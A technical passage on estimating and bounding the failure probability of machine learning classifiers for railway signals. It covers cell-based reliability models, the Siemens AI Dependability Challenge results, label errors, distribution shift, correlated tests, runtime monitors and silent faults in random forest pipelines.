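For dangerous failures alone, the engineer needs less than a full specification. A region is free of them if either a green answer or a red signal is impossible there:

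- The program has proved that the forest answers red everywhere in the region. The true labels do not matter.
- The engineer knows that every signal in the region is green. The forest's answers do not matter, although wrong ones cause needless stops.

Only the rest of the input space can contribute to the failure probability.

### Adding up the unverified part

Suppose a checker has proved that a forest answers red throughout a part of the square that receives 60 percent of the inputs. In another part, which receives 38 percent, the physics of the signal lamps rules out red. The remaining 2 percent fall in a band along the border. Even if the forest were wrong about every signal in this band, the failure probability would be at most 0.02.

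Tests in the band lower this figure. The engineer first records a million independent readings in service, without labels, and finds 20,000 of them in the band. With 97.5 percent confidence, the band's share is then at most 2.03 percent. The engineer next labels 3,000 independent readings from the band and finds no dangerous failure, so with 97.5 percent confidence the failure probability within the band is at most 3.69/3,000, or 0.00123. Both statements hold together with 95 percent confidence, and they give

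failure probability ≤ 0.0203 × 0.00123 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

An ordinary test would need 120,000 labelled readings without an error to reach the same bound. The proof reduces the amount of labelling but not the amount of recording, because finding 3,000 readings in the band takes about 150,000 readings from service.

The weak point is the claim about the lamps. If a dirty lens causes one in 10,000 readings in the supposedly green part to come from a red signal, and the forest answers green there, this adds 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than the calculated bound. The part where the forest is proven to answer red does not depend on this claim.

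### A grid of small cells

Most classifiers have no convenient boxes, so researchers have built a safety model that brings its own. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, cut the input space into small cells and add up the risk cell by cell. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the model. The sum has the same form as the leaf-sum formula for trees, with the cells in place of the leaves:

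failure probability = Σ (probability of cell i) × (misclassified share of cell i)

Both papers demonstrate the method on a dataset of artificial red and green points in a square, which Siemens Mobility published for a challenge. They count both kinds of error, red taken for green and green taken for red, although the method can also count only the dangerous kind. The method has four steps.

The model assumes that all points in a cell have the same true label. Earlier research had found that in common image collections, pictures of different classes are always at least some minimum distance apart, so small enough cells should satisfy the assumption. In the red and green data, the estimated minimum distance was 0.004013. The researchers chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gave 62,500 cells (250 × 250).

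To estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, they used kernel density estimation, which replaces every data point with a small smooth hill and adds up the hills. Multiplying the height of the sum at a cell's centre by the cell's area gives an estimate of the probability that an input falls in that cell. The data points don't need labels, but they must come from the operational profile.

**Estimating the misclassified share.** If all the labelled data in a cell have the same label, that label counts as the true one for the whole cell. If the data include both labels, the whole cell counts as misclassified. If the cell is empty, the classifier labels random points in it, and the most common label counts as the true one. The program then draws random points from the cell and counts how many the classifier gets wrong.

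The model adds up the estimates and combines their variances as if the estimates were all independent. It then treats the total as normally distributed and adds 1.96 standard deviations to get an upper bound at 97.5 percent confidence.

For the red and green data, the estimated failure probability was 0.004891 and the upper bound was 0.004899. The papers list 0.000004 as the variance, but the bound matches their formula only if that figure is the standard deviation. With a variance of 0.000004, the bound would be 0.0088.

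### Why the estimate is probably too low

The bound is only 0.2 percent above the estimate, but the same classifier got 1.8 percent of its test points wrong, almost four times the bound. If the test set had 1,000 points from the operational profile, that would be 18 errors. A failure probability of 0.0049 would produce 18 or more errors in about four out of a million such test sets.

The independence assumption can explain only part of this. The smoothing hills had a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so each data point affects the estimates for thousands of cells, and their errors are correlated. Dependence among 62,500 cells can make the standard deviation at most 250 times larger, which would raise the bound only to about 0.007.

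The wide hills can also hide a concentration of inputs. If some inputs cluster in a strip 0.05 wide, smoothing leaves only about a tenth of their weight there and spreads the rest over the surrounding area. If the classifier often errs in that strip, the estimate will be too low.

The empty cells are a more serious problem. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote selects its wrong label as the true one, so the model counts no errors there. The papers assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

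The tree with its threshold at 0.40 instead of 0.45, for example, mislabels 3.5 percent of evenly spread inputs. If an assessor has 10,000 fresh labelled points, or 0.16 per cell on average, about 85 percent of the cells are empty, both overall and in the faulty strip. The model would count errors only in the other 15 percent and give a failure probability of about 0.005, a seventh of the true value. The error rate on the same 10,000 points would be about 0.035.

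Results on two further artificial data sets support this explanation.

| Data | Test error | Estimate from cells | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green challenge | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

The test error is almost ten times the estimate where points are sparse, but only 1.5 times the estimate where they are dense. Dong and colleagues interpret the lower estimates as a sign that the classifiers are robust, meaning that small changes to the input rarely alter their answers. This may be true, but robustness does not show that the answers are correct.

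The assumption of one true label per cell also fails if the two colours meet at a border with no gap. A border from one side of the square to the other passes through at least 250 cells, or 0.4 percent of the total. If it cuts these cells in half on average, the model's assumed true label is wrong for about 0.2 percent of evenly spread inputs, a large error compared with an estimate of 0.49 percent. The measured distance between the colours does not show whether there is a gap, because the nearest red and green points in any finite sample are some distance apart even when the colours meet.

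### What breaks in high dimensions

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 250 divisions per input, six inputs produce 2.4 × 10¹⁴ cells. With the red and green data, each cell took 0.04 seconds to check. At that rate, checking all the cells for six inputs one after another would take about 300,000 years.

For images, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, divided this smaller space into cells, and checked only the cells where inputs fall most often. They suggest two ways to treat the unchecked cells. The assessor can count them all as misclassified, but this adds 0.01 to the failure probability if they receive 1 percent of the inputs. Or the assessor can assign them the average error of the checked cells, which assumes that rare images are no harder to classify than common ones.

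Dong and colleagues instead picked a random sample of the collected images, tested the classifier on slightly altered versions of each one, and weighted the results by how common such images are. Their error calculation accounts only for the randomness of this sampling, not for the uncertainty about how common the images are or how often the classifier errs around them. It also doesn't cover situations unlike any in the collection.

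Formal proofs can replace random sampling within a cell. If a program proves that the classifier gives the right answer in 90 percent of a cell, the assessor can count the other 10 percent as misclassified. (Both papers say to count the proven share instead, which must be a mistake.) Proofs avoid the risk that a few random points miss a small faulty area, but for neural networks they usually cover regions smaller than a cell.

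### Cells compared with a tree's own leaves

The tree's answer is known throughout a leaf, but the true label may vary, so an engineer has to label fresh points to find out how many are red. For cells, the model assumes that the true label is constant and that the classifier's answer may vary. A computer can therefore run the classifier on any number of random points in the cell, but this provides no evidence about the true label.

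For a tree, randomly sampling points within cells adds little. The thresholds 0.40 and 0.70 are multiples of 0.004, so every cell lies within one leaf of the original three-leaf tree, and the tree gives the same answer for every point in a cell. The vote in an empty cell is therefore unanimous, and its estimated error is always zero. Using the three leaves instead of the cells gives a less misleading result and requires estimating far fewer quantities.

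Unlike leaves, a grid of small cells would register inputs moving towards the border within a leaf. Strips along the border, like those in the five-leaf tree, provide much of the same benefit. For a forest, the boxes where the trees disagree show where to place such strips, but they miss any part of the border where all the trees make the same mistake.

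## A competition that tested safety estimates on artificial data

Zhao and colleagues tried their cell model on red and green points from the AI Dependability Assessment Student Challenge, which Siemens Mobility ran from February to July 2021. The teams had to state how often their classifiers would be wrong. The organisers could check these estimates because they had generated the points and knew every correct answer. According to the call for entries, Siemens Mobility's *Artificial Intelligence Dependability Assessment* (2021), nobody had yet certified a machine learning application to take safety decisions on its own.

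### The rules

Siemens described the task as a game between an assessor and a safety expert. The assessor picks a region of the unit square and a probability distribution over the square, then draws n points from the distribution. Points inside the region are red and all others are green. The safety expert sees only the labelled points, trains a classifier on them, and has to give a non-trivial upper bound on the probability that the classifier mislabels the next point.

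Siemens acted as the assessor, and teams of up to three students acted as the safety expert. Each team received three data sets, A, B and C, which differed in the shape of the region, the distribution and the number of points. An entry could be up to ten pages long and had to contain a bound for each data set, every assumption behind the bounds with a way of checking it, and an outline of how the method would work with more inputs. Teams that passed a first review then labelled new points whose colours only the organisers knew.

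The design removed several difficulties that engineers face with real data. All the labels were correct, the points were independent, their distribution never changed, and the classes did not overlap, so a perfect classifier existed. The target was also moderate, at one dangerous error in 1,000 cases, and Siemens expected safety-critical applications to need much lower rates.

The organisers were less clear about which errors mattered. In the task description, they asked for a bound on errors of both kinds, but in the call for entries they said the team with the best predictions for all points would win. When assessing the results, they compared dangerous errors with the target and treated needless stops as a second criterion. Teams could therefore do badly on safety by aiming for high accuracy, or on accuracy by being very cautious.

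### How much the data could prove

The German account of the competition gives the size of the largest data set as 50,000 points, while the English account gives 10,000. Both give 1,000 points for the smallest. The task description doesn't include sizes, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

The smallest set was too small for a direct test. Even if a team had trained its classifier without these 1,000 points, tested it on all of them and found no errors, the 95 percent bound would have been 0.003, three times the target.

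Whether the largest set has 10,000 or 50,000 points affects how safe a classifier must be to pass. If a team holds back half the points for testing, a set of 10,000 provides 5,000 test cases, and the bound stays below 0.001 only if the classifier makes at most one dangerous error. The classifier has a 90 percent chance of passing if its true rate of dangerous errors is about one-ninth of the target. A set of 50,000 provides 25,000 test cases and allows 16 errors, so a classifier with half the target rate has the same chance.

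### Results

The organisers received 32 entries from 18 universities in 15 countries, covering almost every known type of model. No team gave a theoretical argument that reached the target. More than half of the classifiers did worse on the fresh points than their teams had estimated. A few teams met the target in practice or came very close, but some did so only by labelling an unacceptable number of green points red. The jury awarded five second prizes and three first prizes, which went to the most original approach, the best balance between safety and availability, and the best practical result.

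For a railway, the estimates that were too low are more worrying than the bounds that were too loose to meet the target, because a false bound can let a dangerous classifier into service, while a loose one keeps a classifier out. If all 32 teams had given valid 95 percent bounds for one data set, only one or two should have been false.

Some teams may have looked for the most accurate estimate instead of a 95 percent bound. A team from RWTH Aachen University described the task that way, according to the summary in Ecosyste.ms' *Siemens Mobility's AI Dependability Assessment Challenge*. A fair estimate is too low about half the time, whereas a 95 percent bound should rarely be too low. This cannot explain all the failures, however. Braband, who sat on the jury, was surprised that so many estimates proved wrong even though many relied on ordinary confidence intervals, and also found that teams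 were often careless about assumptions such as independence.

The organisers had guaranteed that the points were independent, but a team lost the benefit of this guarantee if it used its test points to choose a classifier or adjust a threshold.

### Three of the entries

The Aachen team trained a neural network with a loss function that penalised dangerous errors more heavily. When the network's confidence fell below a threshold, the program gave the safer answer. The team estimated misclassification rates of at most 15.23, 8.63 and 5.45 percent for the three data sets. It called these figures, which are all more than 50 times the target, reliable but not guaranteed.

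Deutschmann and Timpl's *dependable classification* also used a neural network and let experts set the penalty for each kind of error. Their program calculated limits on the network's output across a small region around an input. It used linear relaxation, which encloses each non-linear step of the network between two straight lines and carries the resulting limits from layer to layer. If the final range stays on one side of the decision threshold, the label cannot change within the region, but it may still be wrong, as with the stability checks on forests.

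Wei Huang, a doctoral student, won the €3,000 prize for the most original approach, according to the University of Liverpool's *Computer Science PhD student scoops Siemens ‘AI Dependability – Student Challenge’ award*. Huang's project used the cell method that Zhao and colleagues published. Its upper bound for both kinds of error was 0.49 percent, nearly five times the competition's target. The bound was also too low, since the test error was 1.8 percent. The network had misclassified only 0.05 percent of its training points.

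None of these three entries used a decision tree or random forest to classify the points. Braband reported very good results from both support vector machines and neural networks, and saw no clear trend in favour of any algorithm.

A tree would have had trouble with a slanted border. It would need 125 steps, each 0.008 wide, to follow the square's diagonal closely enough for the target. If 10,000 points are spread evenly, a square of that width contains 0.64 points on average, which is too few for CART to place the steps accurately, so the tree would have to label a wider band red.

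### Which assumptions would have helped

Braband offered several explanations for the weak bounds but admitted they were largely speculation. One was that the organisers did not prescribe a confidence level, and many teams chose levels well above 95 percent. This can explain only a small part of the shortfall. For an error-free test, raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent increases the bound from 3.0/n to 6.9/n, a factor of 2.3. A higher confidence level also makes false bounds rarer, so it cannot explain why so many estimates were too low.

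Braband also noted that some teams had not used the guarantee that the classes did not overlap. This guarantee is weak by itself because it means only that every point has one correct colour, however intricate the regions are. It does not determine the colour of a new point between two training points. Siemens had warned in the task description that probably nobody could solve the problem satisfactorily without further assumptions.

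Almost all the teams avoided making assumptions about the data. Braband gave the example of a data set whose points looked evenly spread over the square. A team could have checked this by dividing the square into 100 equal cells and testing whether the number of points per cell varied more than chance would explain.

An even spread becomes useful in combination with an assumption about the shape of the region. Suppose that every red point lies in some upright square of side s that is red throughout, which rules out thin red fingers and tiny red islands. The program answers "green" only if no red training point lies within a distance s of the new point both horizontally and vertically. A red point can then get the answer "green" only if its red square contains none of the n training points. The probability of this is

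(1 − s²)ⁿ

Setting it to 0.001 gives the side s that the team has to assume. The last column of the table applies when red and green meet along a straight vertical line across the whole square.

| Training points | Side s | Points needlessly labelled red, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 2.6% |
| 50,000 | 0.012 | 1.2% |

With these two assumptions, a team could have met the target on average even with 1,000 points and no test data. The shape is much harder to check than the spread. An isolated red island measuring 0.04 by 0.04 has a 20 percent chance of containing none of the 1,000 training points. The program could then label the whole island green, which would make the failure probability 0.0016.

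An even spread was not a safe assumption for every data set either. In the data set that Zhao and colleagues used, the points were denser in the middle of the square, where the border ran. Their method gave an average error of 0.0030 when all cells were weighted equally, and 0.0049 when cells were weighted by how often points fell in them. Assuming an even spread would have lowered the estimate by 39 percent.

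### Whether ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data

According to Braband, all the teams' bounds had the same general form, an observed error rate plus a term for the complexity of the classifier. A typical bound of this kind is

failure probability ≤ observed error rate + c × √((S + ln(1/δ))/n)

where S measures the classifier's complexity, 1 − δ is the confidence level and c is a constant. Because n is under a square root, making the second term ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many points. Braband concluded that without further assumptions, qualifying a classifier for high safety requirements seemed hopeless.

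The hundredfold figure is correct for this formula, but it does not apply to a frozen classifier that makes no errors on fresh test points. In that case the 95 percent bound is 3/n, so a bound ten times smaller needs only ten times the data. Braband and Schäbe had published this rule themselves a few months earlier. Complexity bounds can also shrink in proportion to 1/n when the classifier makes no training errors, as the size bound for decision trees does. The classes in the competition did not overlap, so an error-free classifier was possible in principle.

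The choice of formula could decide whether a team met the target. With 10,000 error-free test points, the exact bound meets the target easily, but Hoeffding's inequality misses it by a factor of 12.

A better formula would not have helped a classifier that was too inaccurate. If a network's true error rate is 1.8 percent, more test data will bring a valid bound closer to 1.8 percent but not below it. The developer has to improve the network or, if the target covers only dangerous errors, make it classify more points as "red".

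### From a square to a railway

Siemens justified the simple task by asking how anyone could solve more complex problems without solving this one. Braband likewise considered solving it necessary, though not sufficient, for solving harder problems. But the competition was harder than some real problems in two respects.

The teams in the competition had at most 50,000 data points, whereas the fleet of 1,000 trains in the earlier example would pass 600,000 red signals in 25 days. The teams also knew less about where their data came from. The colour of a signal lamp follows from its design and the physics of light, but the assessor chose the red region in the competition. Braband proposes supporting the bounds with knowledge of the application and agreeing on standard assumptions, as engineers have done for data transmission. Points in an artificial square provide no such knowledge, so the competition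 tested this approach under unfavourable conditions.

The competition shows that people can badly underestimate a classifier's error rate even with two inputs, correct labels and a stable distribution. On a real railway, where nobody has a complete list of correct answers, such a mistake could go unnoticed until the classifier was in service. The entrants were students who had eleven weeks, so experienced assessors might not make the same mistake.

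No team had solved the task, so the organisers kept the process that generated the data secret to let others try. Dong and colleagues returned to the data in December 2021, but their bound was no lower. No published solution appears to have followed. Researchers in a project on driverless trains, safe.trAIn (2025), still saw no safety standard and no established tools or processes for AI-based perception on railways.

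## When the data do not match operation

The competition's organisers guaranteed correct labels, independent data points and an unchanging distribution. None of these is guaranteed on a real railway, and a violation of any of them can make a calculated bound too low. Engineers can quantify most violations and add the resulting number to the bound.

### Wrong labels

If a labeller records a red signal as green and the tree also labels it green, the test counts a dangerous failure as a correct answer. The opposite mistake, recording a green signal as red, can only make the tree look more dangerous than it is.

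Kläs and colleagues bound the hidden failures by assuming the worst, that every wrong label conceals one:

failure probability ≤ bound from the test + share of wrong labels

Images that confuse people probably confuse classifiers too, so Kläs and colleagues do not rely on label faults and classifier errors being unrelated. If they were unrelated, with one label in 1,000 wrong and one classifier error in 500 images, they would coincide in only two of every million images.

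Their stop-sign detector may miss at most 0.002 of stop signs without a warning. They set aside 0.0005 for use outside the intended conditions, which leaves about 0.0015 for the test. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the test has to show a miss rate of at most 0.0015 − 0.001 = 0.0005. The table gives the required rate and, in brackets, the number of misses it allows in 100,000 images at their confidence level of 99.99 percent.

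| | All labels correct | One label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing set aside | 0.002 (149) | 0.001 (64) |
| 0.0005 set aside for use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 (106) | 0.0005 (25) |

In the second row, the label faults cut the number of permitted misses by three quarters. Under this formula, no test can show a failure probability below the share of wrong labels, however many images it uses.

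The share of wrong labels is itself an estimate. Kläs and colleagues suggest having several people label the same data and measuring how often they agree, but this misses any mistake that all of them make, for instance on a very dark image. On a railway, the developer can instead compare the labels with the signalling system's records. If 30,000 randomly chosen labels all match, and the records are right, the share of wrong labels is at most 10⁻⁴ with 95 percent confidence.

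### A weak region that becomes more common

When the mix of inputs changes, the developer can reuse the old test results by giving each test case a weight. This is called importance weighting. The weight is the probability of such a case in operation divided by its probability in the test:

failure probability in operation ≈ (sum of the weights of the failed cases)/n

Recalculating a tree's risk from new leaf frequencies is a special case in which the groups are the tree's leaves. The groups can also be types of weather or stretches of track.

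Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 100,000 red signals. In low sun, which accounts for 500 of them, the classifier labels ten green. In all other conditions together, it labels another ten green. The failure rate is 20 in 100,000, or 0.0002. On a new line that runs from east to west, low sun is ten times as common and affects 5 percent of red signals. Each low-sun case now has a weight of 0.05/0.005 = 10, and every other case has a weight of 0.95/0.995 = 0.955. The new estimate is

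(10 × 10 + 10 × 0.955)/100,000 = 0.0011

or more than five times the old one.

The bound rises even more, because the low-sun result comes from only 500 tests. With 97.5 percent confidence for each, the failure probability is at most 0.037 in low sun and 0.000185 elsewhere. The weighted total is 0.0020, seven times the bound of 0.00029 for the original line.

Weighting corrects only for how often situations occur. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of the readings changes but the correct label for each reading does not. If the railway installs new lamps and red signals start to give readings that only green signals gave before, reweighting the old test results cannot account for the new errors.

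Weighting cannot make up for a group with no test cases or, as Goldman and Tsotsos note, remove bias within a group. If all 500 low-sun tests took place in summer, the weighted result still reflects only summer conditions for low sun.

Such bias can make a huge sample nearly useless. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a non-random sample of 250,000 people that was no more informative than a random sample of ten. In their formula, the error in the estimate depends on the correlation between whether a case enters the sample and whether the classifier gets it right. When failures are rare, this error can be serious even at correlations far below 0.1, a value they note social scientists call small. Suppose a railway records 1 million of 100 million signal readings, and the classifier gets one reading in 10,000 wrong overall, but only in severe cold, when the recorder is switched off. The correlation is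 then about 0.001. The million recorded readings contain no errors and seem to support an upper bound of 3 in a million on the error rate, which is 33 times too low.

### Inputs outside the intended conditions

A decision tree returns a label for any numeric input, however far it lies from the training data. Its outermost leaves are unbounded, so the green leaf of the original three-leaf tree covers every point with x₁ above 0.40 and x₂ up to 0.70. Suppose a camera update changes the scale of x₁ from 0–1 to 0–255. A red signal that used to have an x₁ of 0.2 now has an x₁ of 51, and if its x₂ is at most 0.70, the tree labels it green.

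A forest has the same weakness. Its answer is constant beyond the outermost thresholds, and all 25 trees may vote green there, so checking for disagreement between the trees can miss the problem.

A simple scope check rejects any reading outside the range of the training data. It would catch the change of scale and would rarely reject a signal needlessly. If a new reading comes from the same distribution as n training readings, the chance that it is lower or higher than all of them is at most 2/(n + 1). With 10,000 training points and two inputs, the chance of needlessly rejecting a signal is therefore at most four in 10,000. However, the check misses unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values and new kinds of signal whose readings fall within the training range.

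Kläs and colleagues account for what a scope check misses with a separate term. Write p for the failure probability within the intended conditions, s for the share of inputs outside them, and c for the share of those that the check catches. Because nobody can test representatively outside the intended conditions, they assume that the classifier always fails there:

failure probability ≤ p(1 − s) + s(1 − c)

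In the example, the detector is meant for German roads, but a driver may cross into France, or the authorities may redesign the signs. The estimate of s comes from fleet data and expert judgement, and it increases over time. With s = 0.0005, half of the cases come from driving abroad, and a location check catches 99 percent of those. This makes c equal to 0.495 and reduces the second term from 0.0005 to about 0.00025.

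More advanced checks test whether an image is unfamiliar. Measuring c for them would require a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, which nobody has. Developers can measure only how often such a check rejects acceptable images. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend these checks as a last line of defence but doubt that they belong in the calculation. A train can stop when images look unfamiliar, but Goldman and Tsotsos note that a car on a motorway cannot pause its perception.

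Developers' own data may also fall outside the conditions the system is intended for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of 12,212 synthetic training images to detect runways during landing. Only 64 percent of the images showed the runway from a position and angle within the limits set for the system.

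### How much a thousand video frames are worth

Frames of the same signal tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of separate signals. If a test has n frames, with m frames of each signal, and the errors on two frames of the same signal have a correlation of ρ, then

effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise estimate of the error rate. The table applies the formula to 100,000 error-free frames, 50 for each of 2,000 signals. The last column uses the result as n in the 3/n rule, which is only a rough guide here unless ρ is 0 or 1.

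| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 16,900 | 0.00018 |
| 0.5 | 3,900 | 0.00077 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0015 |

Without any errors in the test, the developer cannot measure ρ. The cautious choice is ρ = 1, which means counting each signal once.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review why failures cluster. Successive inputs follow a path through the input space, and once the path enters a region where the software fails, it tends to stay there for a while. Their model adds one number to the failure probability p: the probability λ that another failure follows a failure. Failures then come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ), so for small p a new run starts with a probability of about p(1 − λ) per input. An error-free test limits how often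 runs start, and the bound becomes roughly

p ≤ 3/(n(1 − λ))

If λ is 0.9, the developer needs ten times as many tests as the 3/n rule requires.

Salako and Zhao use this model for conservative Bayesian inference and find that in some cases an assessor should be less confident after a test without failures than after a test with a few. This may be because isolated failures are evidence against long runs of failures, while a test without failures could have missed long runs that occur rarely. They also find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, a growing number of tests without failures can eventually lower that confidence further.

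Images that are not neighbouring frames can also be dependent. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway in the same subset of their data, because pictures of one runway are too alike to use for both training and validation. Their 2,212 test images show only 79 runways, so a feature of one runway that causes detection errors could affect about 28 images.

### Comparing operating data with training data

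A monitor can look for changes while the classifier is in use. *SafeML*, by Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, proposes one that needs no true labels in operation. During training, the monitor stores a curve for each input in each class, showing the share of readings at or below each value. In operation, it collects a batch of readings, groups them by predicted label, and computes the same curves.

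The program then measures how far apart the old and new curves are. One measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between them. If x₁ is at or below 0.7 in 40 percent of the green readings from training but 55 percent of the green readings from operation, the distance is at least 0.15. When the distance is small, the system carries on. When it is somewhat too large, the program collects more data, and when it is far too large, a person or a backup system takes over.

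Aslansefat and colleagues also used the distances to estimate accuracy on artificial data with two inputs and two classes. On one data set, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance gave an estimate of 93 percent for both a classification tree and a random forest. This was cautious, since their lowest true accuracies were 98.7 and 99.6 percent. But the estimate was 77 percent for a linear classifier whose accuracy fell to 51 percent, which was far too high for the classifier that most needed a warning.

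The size of the batch limits what the monitor can detect. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) calculated that they needed 91 samples to detect a difference in simulated driving data, and added a margin to reach 120, or four seconds of video. In the low-sun example, the share of the weak region rises from 0.5 to 5 percent, which moves any curve for red signals by at most 4.5 percentage points. Chance alone moves the curve for 120 independent readings by more than 12 points in one batch out of 20. The monitor would need about 900 readings to distinguish a 4.5-point gap from chance at that level, even though the failure probability has risen fivefold. If one normal batch in 20 exceeds the alarm threshold, four-second batches would also cause 45 false alarms an hour, and probably more, because consecutive frames are not independent.

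Farhad and colleagues found that wrongly classified data were further from the training data than correctly classified data. For a random forest, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances were 0.107 and 0.034, respectively. They then tested alarms with a nearest-neighbour classifier, comparing batches in which every answer was wrong with batches in which about 80 percent were right. They did not test batches in between, which are harder to tell apart. They found a usable threshold for moderate drivers, but the trade-off between missed and false alarms was much worse for dangerous drivers.

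*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) feeds SafeML's result into a risk model for a platoon of self-driving vehicles. The model is a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables whose probabilities change as evidence arrives. It combines SafeML's result for the image with the recognised speed limit, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, and sensor quality.

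Without SafeML, the network assigned the highest probability to "fully safe" even in some cases where the classifier had misclassified the speed limit. When SafeML raised an alarm, a critical classifier failure became the most likely state, with a probability of up to 54 percent, and the vehicle switched to a simpler driving mode. The alarm had this effect even when speed and distance were normal.

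The published results cover very few cases. In a table of ten, SafeML raised eight alarms, two of them for signs the classifier had read correctly. The network gave 54 percent for one of these false alarms and for several real errors, so the figure reflects the alarm rather than the actual danger. Arshadizadeh and colleagues regard false alarms as harmless because the fallback is safe, but on a railway each one could stop a train. They also acknowledge that SafeML occasionally misses errors, but they don't give the rate, which is needed to calculate the remaining risk.

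### The risk that a monitor leaves

Suppose a classifier has a failure probability of p, and a monitor raises an alarm for a share d of those failures. If the railway treats every alarm as red, the remaining failure probability is

p × (1 − d)

A monitor that catches 90 percent of failures reduces a failure probability of 0.001 to 0.0001. To reach 0.00001, it has to catch 99 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it does takes about 300 failures, all of them caught. At one failure per 1,000 cases, the developer needs about 300,000 cases. Testing the classifier and monitor together for the same target also takes about 300,000 cases, so the monitor makes the system safer without reducing the amount of testing. Developers can produce failures faster by blurring or darkening images, but the measured detection rate d then applies only to those disturbances.

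Testing the detector and monitor together also gives a tighter bound on the probability of a failure without an alarm. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a detector fails on about 200 of 100,000 images, and a monitor catches 85 of these failures. When the two are bounded separately at 99.99 percent confidence, the detector's failure probability is at most 0.0026 and the monitor catches at least 30 percent of failures, so the combined bound is 0.0026 × 0.70, or 0.0018. Calculating the bound directly from the 115 failures without an alarm gives 0.0016. Adding 0.0005 for use outside the intended conditions brings the total to 0.0021, so this detector would narrowly miss its target of 0.002.

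Published detection rates are often based on few failures. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports that a monitor for a pedestrian detector gave a warning in over 93 percent of failure cases and missed two. That implies about 30 cases, so the true share of missed failures could be almost 20 percent at 95 percent confidence. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent.

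Dario and colleagues evaluated three kinds of monitor on their runway detector, which got 20.2 percent of the test images wrong. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude, another image properties such as brightness, and the third the neural network's internal values. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Monitor | Wrong and accepted, share of all images | Correct but rejected, share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
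|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but mainly because they rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left errors on 12.0 percent of all images instead of 10.5 percent. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

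The share of errors caught also depended on the disturbance. When the researchers added mild noise to the images, the image-property monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting almost every image. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught 16 percent of the errors, so no single value of d describes such a monitor.

### Using a forest to find a missing condition

Weights and scope checks work only for recorded conditions. If nobody records fog, the developer cannot correct for a foggier line. Random forests can help find such gaps by modelling when another classifier fails.

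Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assessment*, trained forests to predict the reliability of output from YOLOv5, a neural network that finds objects in images and draws a box around each one. The forests used safety-relevant conditions in the surroundings to predict the network's confidence score and how much its boxes would shift or change size. The predictions were reliable only within limits, and those for the boxes only when the deviations were small.

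In a follow-up in *AI for Safety*, Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023) looked for the causes of such gaps. They examined the groups of data that the trees formed and used elimination to check whether the problem lay in the inputs, the data or the model. In their case study, the problem was a missing input, fog density.

The reasoning resembles the search for weak leaves in a single tree. If a detector sometimes works and sometimes fails under conditions that look identical in the records, some unrecorded condition, such as fog density, may differ. Once the developer records fog density, foggy scenes can form a group with its own test cases and weight. The method can reveal only conditions that caused failures in the available data, so tests run only in clear weather would not reveal fog as a cause of failure.

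### Coding faults in forest pipelines

All these corrections assume that the program tested is the program in service. A coding mistake can break that assumption without causing a crash or an error message. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (Meijer, Ohl and colleagues, 2026) calls such mistakes silent semantic faults and lists 11 kinds for random forests. They include poorly chosen settings, training data with too few examples of one class, and steps connected incorrectly.

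One of these faults is preparing the training data and later data differently. For example, a program may number weather descriptions alphabetically, so that "clear", "fog" and "rain" become 0, 1 and 2. If the program renumbers them in service using data without fog, "rain" becomes 1, and the forest treats rain as fog. Even a perfect test of the original program would not reveal this. Another fault is splitting training and test data by their order in the file instead of at random. If the file is sorted by camera, the test data may come from only one camera.

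Meijer and colleagues built a tool that finds such faults without running the code. It draws a graph of every step from loading the data to making predictions, then checks the graph against 46 rules for using a popular machine learning library. To find faults that depend on the data, the tool needs only summary statistics, so a company can keep its data confidential.

They ran the tool on programs that users had published on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. The most common finding was a missing random seed, which makes a result hard to reproduce but does not make it wrong. Excluding missing seeds, the tool found faults in 573 of 5,563 programs (10 percent) without using their data, and in 81 of 451 (18 percent) when it had the data. Two reviewers checked a sample and agreed on 31 findings, of which 29 were real faults. Only about 60 percent of the findings about differences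 in data preparation were correct. Nobody measured how many faults the tool missed, and Kaggle programs may be less carefully written than railway software.

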